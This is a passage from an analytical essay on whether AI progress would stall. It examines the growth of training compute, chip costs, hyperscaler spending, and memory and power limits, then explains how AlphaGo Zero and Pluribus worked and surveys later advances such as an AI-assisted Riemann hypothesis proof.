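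Cannell expressly included low-precision design, so on those terms the forecast has come true two years early, though the split was somewhat off. Cannell's pessimism about the underlying technology also looks justified. A tenfold gain at 16 bits by the end of 2028 would require chips to become 4.5 times as efficient in two years, but at Epoch AI's trend of 40 per cent a year, their efficiency would only double.

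## How long spending can make up for slower gains in chips

Better chips accounted for only a small part of the growth in AI's computing power. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, much faster than any estimate of growth in price-performance. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer.

### The arithmetic of growth

The compute of a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run. The number of chips is the money spent on them divided by the price of one, and speed divided by price is price-performance. So, from one year to the next,

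growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in training time

Spending here means the purchase price of the chips. Many published figures instead count only the cost of the hours a run uses, as if the chips were rented. Those figures already include training time, so the last factor is not needed.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, price-performance grows 1.4-fold, and training time stays the same. Spending must then grow about 2.9-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.4). If price-performance stops improving but spending keeps growing at that rate, compute grows about 190-fold in five years instead of 1,024-fold. Closing that 5.4-fold gap takes another 1.6 years of spending growth. Whether or not chips improve, the cost of a training run also grows 190-fold in five years, from $100 million to $19 billion, for example.

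Measured growth rates lead to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020 and growth in price-performance at 49 per cent a year since 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Spending on chips must therefore have grown about 2.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49 ÷ 1.4). On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for 54 per cent of the growth in compute, better chips for 25 per cent and longer runs for 21 per cent. The table extends these rates for five years and then removes one source of growth at a time.

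| What happens | Growth in compute per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 5.0× | 3,125× |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 580× |
| Price-performance stops improving | 3.4× | 425× |
| Both stop | 2.4× | 79× |
| Spending stops growing, the rest continues | 2.1× | 40× |

The shares are approximate because the rates come from different periods, but a separate estimate supports them. Epoch AI finds that training costs, counted by the hour, rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute.

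The 49 per cent is an average over the chips that companies bought, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, so the move to shorter numbers does not inflate the result. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced the H100. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much. Google's figure is higher partly because it pays only what the chips cost to procure, without Nvidia's profit margin. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get more performance for its money even if transistors do not improve, but avoiding the margin is a one-time saving.

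### The training run that would cost more than US GDP

In their January 2022 report *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET asked how long compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found in its 2018 analysis of the same name. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. It cost about $450 on Google's cloud if the chips ran at full speed.

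At that price GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would have cost $1.65 million for some 3,600 petaFLOPS-days. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic, because real training runs never keep the chips fully busy, but they used the low price throughout to avoid exaggerating. By the end of 2021, the trendline had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or more than $450 million. From there the cost would rise 11.5-fold a year:

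| Date | Cost of one training run on the trendline |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP in today's money |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP |

These dates assume that the price of compute stays constant, as it had for some years. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5 per cent more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Lohn and Musser then repeated the calculation with falling prices. If price-performance doubled every four years, a training run would cost more than US GDP in November 2026, five months later than with constant prices. If it doubled every two years, the delay would be 11 months, to May 2027.

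The delay is short because compute on the trendline doubles seven times in two years, and halving the price of compute cancels only one of those doublings. The cost then doubles about six times in two years instead of seven, which stretches the remaining four and a half years by a sixth, or about nine months. That is close to the 11 months that Lohn and Musser calculated. Moore's law could also have done little to prolong the tenfold yearly growth that worried Pesenti.

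Better chips account for a larger share of the growth in compute when that growth is slower. A doubling of price-performance every two years accounts for 14 per cent of the growth when compute grows 11.5-fold a year, while today's gains in price-performance account for a quarter of it when compute grows fivefold a year. If budgets stopped growing and training runs stopped getting longer, all further growth would have to come from better chips.

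Lohn and Musser also examined two physical limits, the supply of accelerators and the difficulty of coordinating them. They generously estimated that about 35 million accelerators went into data centres each year. Even so, by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would have needed every data-centre accelerator in the world for three years. If the true number were ten times higher, that date would be only one year later. As for coordination, one of the largest models of 2021 had trained on 4,480 GPUs, and the traffic between processors was "arguably the main impediment" to larger models.

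They expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and suspected it already had, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trendline predicted for its release date. After that, further progress would have to come from efficient algorithms, better hardware and models built for particular applications, but they doubted these could fully make up for slower growth in compute.

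### What happened to compute, costs and progress

The trend had broken before Lohn and Musser wrote. Grok 4, the largest training run on record, took about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days in 2025. A model on the old trendline would have used about a thousand times as much by then. Grok 3 was the first model above 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Compute still grew quickly, at fivefold a year, compared with 11.5-fold before. Coordination proved less of an obstacle than Lohn and Musser feared: the largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

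Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders calculate it from the compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide the number of operations by the speed the chips achieve to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly rent. If Grok 4 trained on chips like the H100, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second, and achieved 35 per cent of that speed, it needed about 400 million chip-hours. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run cost between $600 million and $1.2 billion. At the cloud price of 2022 and the same 35 per cent, it would have cost $7.4 billion. Cheaper computing clearly saved a lot of money on a run of this size, although the comparison is rough because one price is a list price and the other is an estimate of the market.

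*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) tracks the most expensive known training run in Epoch AI's database, in constant 2023 dollars. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling every year. Epoch AI's dashboard shows faster growth, at 3.5-fold a year, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a secret run may have cost more. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027, which still looks about right.

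Companies have thus repeatedly paid the nine-figure sums that Pesenti thought nobody could afford. They have also spent billions of dollars on research, but not on a single run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training of the models it released. Denain and Wu found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

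This division of spending helps explain why the largest training runs grew more slowly than budgets. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that a company wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a long run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

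AI progress did not slow when the compute trend did. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that developers would turn to better methods, but were too doubtful about how much those methods would achieve. Developers' total compute also grew faster than the compute used in their largest training runs. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

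### How long a run can usefully take

Longer runs are the cheapest way to get more compute from a given set of chips, but past a certain length a developer does better to start later. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time but means using older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor G each year, a run of T years ending on that date provides effective compute proportional to T × G^(−T), which is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln G.

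If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, G is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. Epoch AI reaches the same figure, with a 90 per cent interval of about 6 to 14 months. If runs keep getting longer at the present rate, they will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add more chips to keep compute growing as fast.

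Slower gains in chips would loosen this limit slightly. If chips stopped improving altogether, developers would have less reason to wait, and the best length would rise to 10.9 months. This would give them a one-time gain of about a quarter more compute from the same chips.

### The money

A few cloud companies pay for most of the world's AI data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending (on buildings and equipment) at $777 billion in 2026, up from $416 billion in 2025 and $154 billion in 2023. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of that.

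The growth identity also fits the industry as a whole. The companies' capital spending has grown about 70 per cent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, which matches the yearly growth factor that Epoch AI measures for the computing power of AI chips sold.

Epoch AI found that the operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was growing 23 per cent a year, a third of the rate of their capital spending, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had happened by the end of October. Epoch AI's trend had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta in late 2027, but Fitzgerald reports that in that quarter both already spent more than they took in. Alphabet's result included a European fine and a large bill for inventory, so it may overstate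 the change.

Further growth in spending now has to come from savings, loans or new shares, so it depends on investors' confidence. 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that the five companies have already committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years.

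Observers disagree on whether money is already the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors have since lent nearly all the money for the project. The Information reports the opposite view, that capital, "not compute", is emerging as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who puts the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at $38 billion.

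Both views could be correct, for different companies. The Information drew on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and are far smaller than Amazon or Google. Anthropic's lenders relied on bigger companies. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans, and most of that money was lent at 5.75 per cent interest. Lenders without Broadcom's promise, who would also be repaid last, asked for 8.5 per cent. A company without such a partner would find it harder to borrow, so a lack of money probably already limits the smaller builders but not yet the largest.

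In the longer run, the size of the economy limits spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so for a few years they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, a share of 20 per cent doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's total also quadruples.

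Price-performance is rising 49 per cent a year, so quadrupling the world's compute every year requires spending to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US GDP. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. But its dashboard describes the present trends in compute and cost as likely to continue through 2030. Both can be true only if the leading developers take over most of the world's AI chips by then.

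Financial analysts expect spending to level off much sooner. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then no more than $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such forecasts have been far too low before. The Next Web (2026) reported that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But if the forecast of level spending is correct, chips will matter more than at any time since the boom began. The table below illustrates what would happen to the world's stock of AI compute, assuming that new compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year and that nobody retires old chips.

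| Spending on chips | Price-performance | World's AI compute after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows about 70% a year | Grows 49% a year | 15.6× |
| Flat | Grows 49% a year | 5.2× |
| Flat | Stops improving | 2.8× |

Even in the worst case the stock almost triples, because a flat budget still buys new chips every year, so Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" when spending stops growing. But the last two rows differ by nearly a factor of two. That gap would come entirely from the chips, and it would keep widening.

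### Chips and memory

Memory, already one of the limits on the output of AI chips in 2025, has since become more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it made up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) summarises an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which gives two reasons: only three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, and Moore's law has effectively ended for memory. When memory cells shrank quickly, a factory could produce more bits each year from the same number of wafers. Now that density takes a decade to double, most of any increase in output has to come from new factories, which take years to build, so the slowdown in memory chips is already raising the price of AI.

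The chip shortage affects renters most directly. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which cancels roughly eight months of progress in price-performance at the usual rate. Lohn and Musser had warned that demand could push prices up in this way. If money were a tighter limit than chip supply, one would expect unsold chips and falling rents. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late with new capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

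Even so, chip supply is growing quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by 65 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, to about 800,000 chips, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are also faster. The industry analyst Dylan Patel expects logic chips and memory to be the main limits on AI by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of Patel's views. The prediction about memory is better supported because memory is already scarce.

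### Electricity

Patel does not expect electricity to hold back AI in the United States, because the country can add 20 gigawatts a year from gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid improvements. At that pace it would add 80 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030. The consultancy McKinsey, cited by The Information, projects that data centres worldwide could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. The new American supply could meet about half of that demand if Patel's figure is right and AI companies get most of the new power.

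Better chips save a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year while compute quadrupled, and more efficient chips account for the difference. To quadruple its compute in both 2026 and 2027, OpenAI would need about 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if efficiency kept improving at that rate, and 30 if efficiency stopped improving. The company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, so it seems to be planning for somewhat slower growth in compute.

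Developers may reach the limits of a single site before those of the national grid, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If Colossus 2 trained one model on all its chips for 90 days, at 35 per cent of their peak speed, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as Grok 4 took. If the computation used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach this level in about November 2026, so Colossus 2, the largest existing site, is just big enough. Meta's Hyperion, the next record holder, should have 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, but the trend rises about 6.5-fold between November 2026 and then. To stay on it, developers would have to train for longer, use fewer bits per number or spread one run over several sites.

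## Whether the successes at Go and poker were a peak

The fourth premise is that AI peaked with AlphaGo and Pluribus and that a plateau follows. In 2020, most of the doubts behind this premise were about whether techniques that win games could do much else, a question researchers were asking at the time. The answer depends partly on how the programs worked.

### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. Most positions allow hundreds of moves, so a program cannot examine every line of play. It is also hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo's first win against a professional as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away.

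AlphaGo used two neural networks. The policy network gave each possible move a probability, and the value network estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts. It then improved the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. In this case, the reward was for winning the game. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner, using games that the program played against itself.

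During a match, Monte Carlo tree search combined the two networks. It explored many sequences of moves, concentrating on moves the policy network rated highly. It evaluated the resulting positions using the value network's estimates and quick simulated games played to the end. An early version of the program beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

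### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one that produces both the move probabilities, p, and the estimate of the winner, v. They also dropped the quick simulated games. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

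Q + c × P × √(ΣN) ÷ (1 + N)

where Q is the average estimate of the positions reached through that move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has neglected.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 tries and an average of 0.50, so it scores 0.50 + 0.5 × 10 ÷ 81 = 0.56. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 tries and an average of 0.45, so it scores 0.45 + 0.1 × 10 ÷ 5 = 0.65. The search tries B next, although A has the higher average. If B's average stays at 0.45, its bonus shrinks with each try, and after five more tries the search returns to A. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 such simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds per move.

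The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from it. Training repeats four steps, which in practice run in parallel:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using the search for every move.
2. For each position, the program stores the share of tries that each move received, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
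3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty that discourages memorising. This pulls v towards the actual result and p towards the search's preferences.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. This network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had learned partly from human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

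For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and eventually played new variations of its own more often. It learned "ladders", a simple way of capturing stones, only much later in training, although human beginners learn them early.

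The search mattered as much as the learning. The final network scored 3,055 on the Elo scale when it played the move it rated highest without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. A 200-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning about 75 per cent of games, so a player 2,130 points ahead would win practically every game.

### Pluribus

Unlike Go players, poker players cannot see everything in the game, because their opponents' cards are hidden. A player who bets only with strong cards reveals that they are strong, so good players vary their actions unpredictably. With two players, a clear target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one player wins what the other loses and the rules favour neither, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average.

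The guarantee does not hold with six players. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm show why with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a spot from a different arrangement, the spots will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on finding an equilibrium and aimed to beat professionals in practice.

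Pluribus also learned by self-play, but its method, counterfactual regret minimisation, does not need a neural network. After each simulated hand, the program calculates what every other action would have earned. It can do this because it has access to the strategies of all six copies of itself. The regret for an action is what that action would have earned minus what the current strategy earned on average. The program adds up each action's regrets and chooses actions with larger totals more often.

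In the invented example below, a player can fold, call or raise, and the results are in dollars. The program follows the usual rule of picking each action with a probability proportional to that action's total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: chance of choosing the action | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| What it would have earned | 0 | +30 | +60 |
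| Regret (earnings minus the average of 30) | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| Round 2: chance of choosing the action | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| What it would have earned | 0 | +20 | −40 |
| Regret (earnings minus the average of −40) | +40 | +60 | 0 |
| Total regret | +10 | +60 | +30 |
| Round 3: chance of choosing the action | 10% | 60% | 30% |

By round 2 the opponents have adapted, so always raising loses money, and the player switches to a mixture. The random play of round 1 still affects that mixture. To reduce this influence faster, Pluribus multiplied the regrets of each early round by the round's number. In the example, this doubles the regrets of round 2 and gives a mixture of 25, 60 and 15 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, round 1 has a weight of about 1 in 500,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

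Poker has far too many situations to treat one by one, so Pluribus considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at a time and grouped similar hands, such as a nine-high straight and a ten-high straight. Eight days of self-play on this simplified game, using one 64-core server, produced a complete but coarse strategy called the blueprint. Pluribus followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds, then searched a few moves ahead for a better strategy in later rounds.

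Looking ahead is harder when players hide information. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that assumes its opponent picks each option a third of the time will find that always playing rock does as well as any other strategy. A real opponent would notice and always play paper. Pluribus avoided this mistake by assuming that every player could choose among four strategies for continuing past the point where its search stopped: the blueprint strategy, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. An unbalanced strategy then scores poorly because opponents can choose a continuation that exploits it. Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets revealed little about its actual cards.

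Thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, played 10,000 hands against Pluribus over 12 days, five at a time. Pluribus's winnings averaged 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind is a forced bet, here $100, so this came to about $4.80 a hand. Brown and Sandholm calculated these results with a statistical method that removes much of the luck. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths.

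The professionals' test alone leaves some room for doubt. Brown and Sandholm's one-sided analysis gave a 2.8 per cent chance of so large a profit by luck, but the ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from −1 to 97, which just includes zero. The second test gave a 1.4 per cent chance. If the two tests are independent, luck would produce profits this large in both only about once in 2,500 tries (0.028 × 0.014 ≈ 0.0004). Pluribus was very probably better than its opponents, though by how much is uncertain.

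### Comparing the compute

Sandholm and Noam Brown had built Libratus, which beat four professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) gives the computing time for Libratus and the six-player program.

| Program | Training | Hardware during play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Several months | 48 TPUs | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
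| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3 days | 4 TPUs | 100–0 against AlphaGo |
| Libratus, 2017 | About 15 million core-hours | 1,400 processor cores | Beat four professionals over 120,000 hands |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 12,400 core-hours | 28 processor cores | Beat professionals at six-player poker |

Brown and Sandholm estimated that training Pluribus cost about $144. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus would have cost about $174,000, roughly 1,200 times as much. A reduction of that size is slightly more than ten doublings, which would have taken about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, but the two programs were about two and a half years apart. Over the same period, language models would have become only about 13 times as efficient at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 2.8-fold a year.

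The comparison is uneven, however. Core-hours measure time, and a newer core does more computation in an hour. Libratus's figure covers the development of its strategies and may include more than one final computation. Pluribus also played six-player poker, which is harder than the two-player game Libratus played, so in that respect the ratio understates the gain. But Pluribus won at a lower rate than Libratus, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Above all, this is a single, unusually favorable example, and the programs' method relies on the structure of poker. It shows that a better algorithm can match decades of chip improvement, but not that such algorithms appear regularly.

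Sources disagree about the hardware AlphaGo used in its match against Lee Sedol. Brown and Sandholm give 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and Scientific American repeats this, but Silver and colleagues, who built the program, report 48 TPUs. AlphaGo Zero played on only four TPUs, far fewer chips than either figure, but training it took much more hardware. If a game lasts about 200 moves, its 4.9 million training games at 0.4 seconds a move add up to more than 12 years of play. To finish in three days, DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once. Piekniewski's complaint about an "obscene amount of compute" was fair for AlphaGo Zero, though not for Pluribus.

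### The case for a peak

The successes did peak in one sense, because the researchers ran out of famous games. In 2019 Brown told Scientific American that the team would "close the books on poker", since Pluribus had reached the last milestone in the game.

The more serious case is that games are unusual problems. A program can simulate a game perfectly, so practice takes only computing time, and every game ends with a clear result. There is no such simulator for driving a car or answering a customer's question. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero used "perfect knowledge of the game rules" to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. They wrote that their approach applied most directly to games with no hidden information in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

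Some of the victories also did not last. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the systems after playing against them more.

When the BBC asked researchers in January 2020 whether an AI winter was coming, many held similar views. Gary Marcus of New York University saw "a growing realisation that current techniques can only carry us so far" and wanted "real innovation". Verena Rieser spoke of a plateau. Edward Grefenstette thought that adding data and compute had brought impressive advances but would not suit every problem, and that AI needed to learn from less data and generalise more. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that companies with an interest in doing so had somewhat overhyped AI's abilities.

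Others in the same survey were more hopeful. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, said that "we're only just scratching the surface of what might be possible" and expected the next decade to bring more general systems. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought AI was still in its "wonder years", and Katja Hofmann of Microsoft thought it was moving into a new phase. Brendan Dixon responded to the survey in Mind Matters' *So Is an AI Winter Really Coming This Time?* He expected deep learning to endure as a flexible way of matching patterns, but did not expect anything "even close to surpassing human intelligence".

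For the argument about chips, a peak must mean that AI as a whole gained little new ability for several years after 2019, at least outside games. It would not be enough for self-play and tree search to be of little use elsewhere, because other methods could take over.

### What became of the game-playing methods

DeepMind soon extended AlphaGo Zero's method to other games. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with nearly the same algorithm. In 2019, MuZero no longer needed to be given the rules. It learned its own model of how a game responds to each move and used that model to plan.

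DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and new materials. Protein folding did bring DeepMind's next great success. In November 2020, ten months after the BBC's survey, its program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. But AlphaFold used neither self-play nor tree search, and learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out.

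Language models also depend on human data. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than "those that rely on human expertise". Yet the most capable systems of the following years began by learning from enormous amounts of human-written text. Developers then added reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding a model when it solved a mathematics problem or wrote a program that passed its tests. DeepMind trained the original AlphaGo in the same order, first to imitate experts and then on its own games.

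Reinforcement learning therefore carried over, though models no longer start from scratch. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists it as one of four drivers of recent progress, along with pre-training, the compute a model uses for each answer, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. Using more compute for each answer also has a parallel in the games, where AlphaGo Zero gained over 2,000 Elo points by searching. Brown later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

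Tree search itself proved harder to transfer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried the method for its reasoning model R1 without success, partly because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game. R1 instead reasons by writing out a long chain of steps. Tree search did better in formal mathematics, where a computer can check each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which was based on AlphaZero's method, helped solve four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

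Regret minimisation has remained a method for strategic problems with hidden information. Sandholm's companies licensed the technology for uses in business, medicine and defence, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Language models do not learn by regret minimisation, and the sceptics were partly right about the methods. Learning from automatically scored attempts and computing longer before answering both spread beyond games, but the complete methods behind AlphaGo Zero and Pluribus have been used mainly for problems that resemble games.

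### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

AI as a whole did not stall. AlphaFold and GPT-3 both appeared in 2020, within a year of the BBC's survey. The Epoch Capabilities Index was also rising before reasoning models sped up progress in 2024.

The most striking results since Go and poker have come in mathematics. According to Todd, AI systems scored 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with known answers. A result on the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed two months later. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that there is a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate.

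On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and a more general form of it, made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the classical hypothesis and does not exploit a bug in the checker. *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the groups as having "full confidence" in the proof.

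Alpöge guided Claude for months, from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other results needed much less guidance. Torres cites a report that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

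Claude's proof was a far greater achievement than winning at Go, even if mathematics is a kind of game. Like a game, mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check any number of attempted proofs, so it is well suited to reinforcement learning. But checking proofs does not show which unproved statement is worth trying next, and playing against a copy of itself would not have given Claude a series of ever closer approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. According to a mathematician whom Torres cites, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

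### Games without rules or practice

Addressing the objection about unlimited practice requires a test that a system cannot rehearse for. ARC-AGI-3 comes close. It consists of simple turn-based games on a screen, with no instructions or stated goal, and people can solve all of them. A player must work out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. It turned each game into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the position. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later reached 100 per cent, again only with an adapted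 setup.

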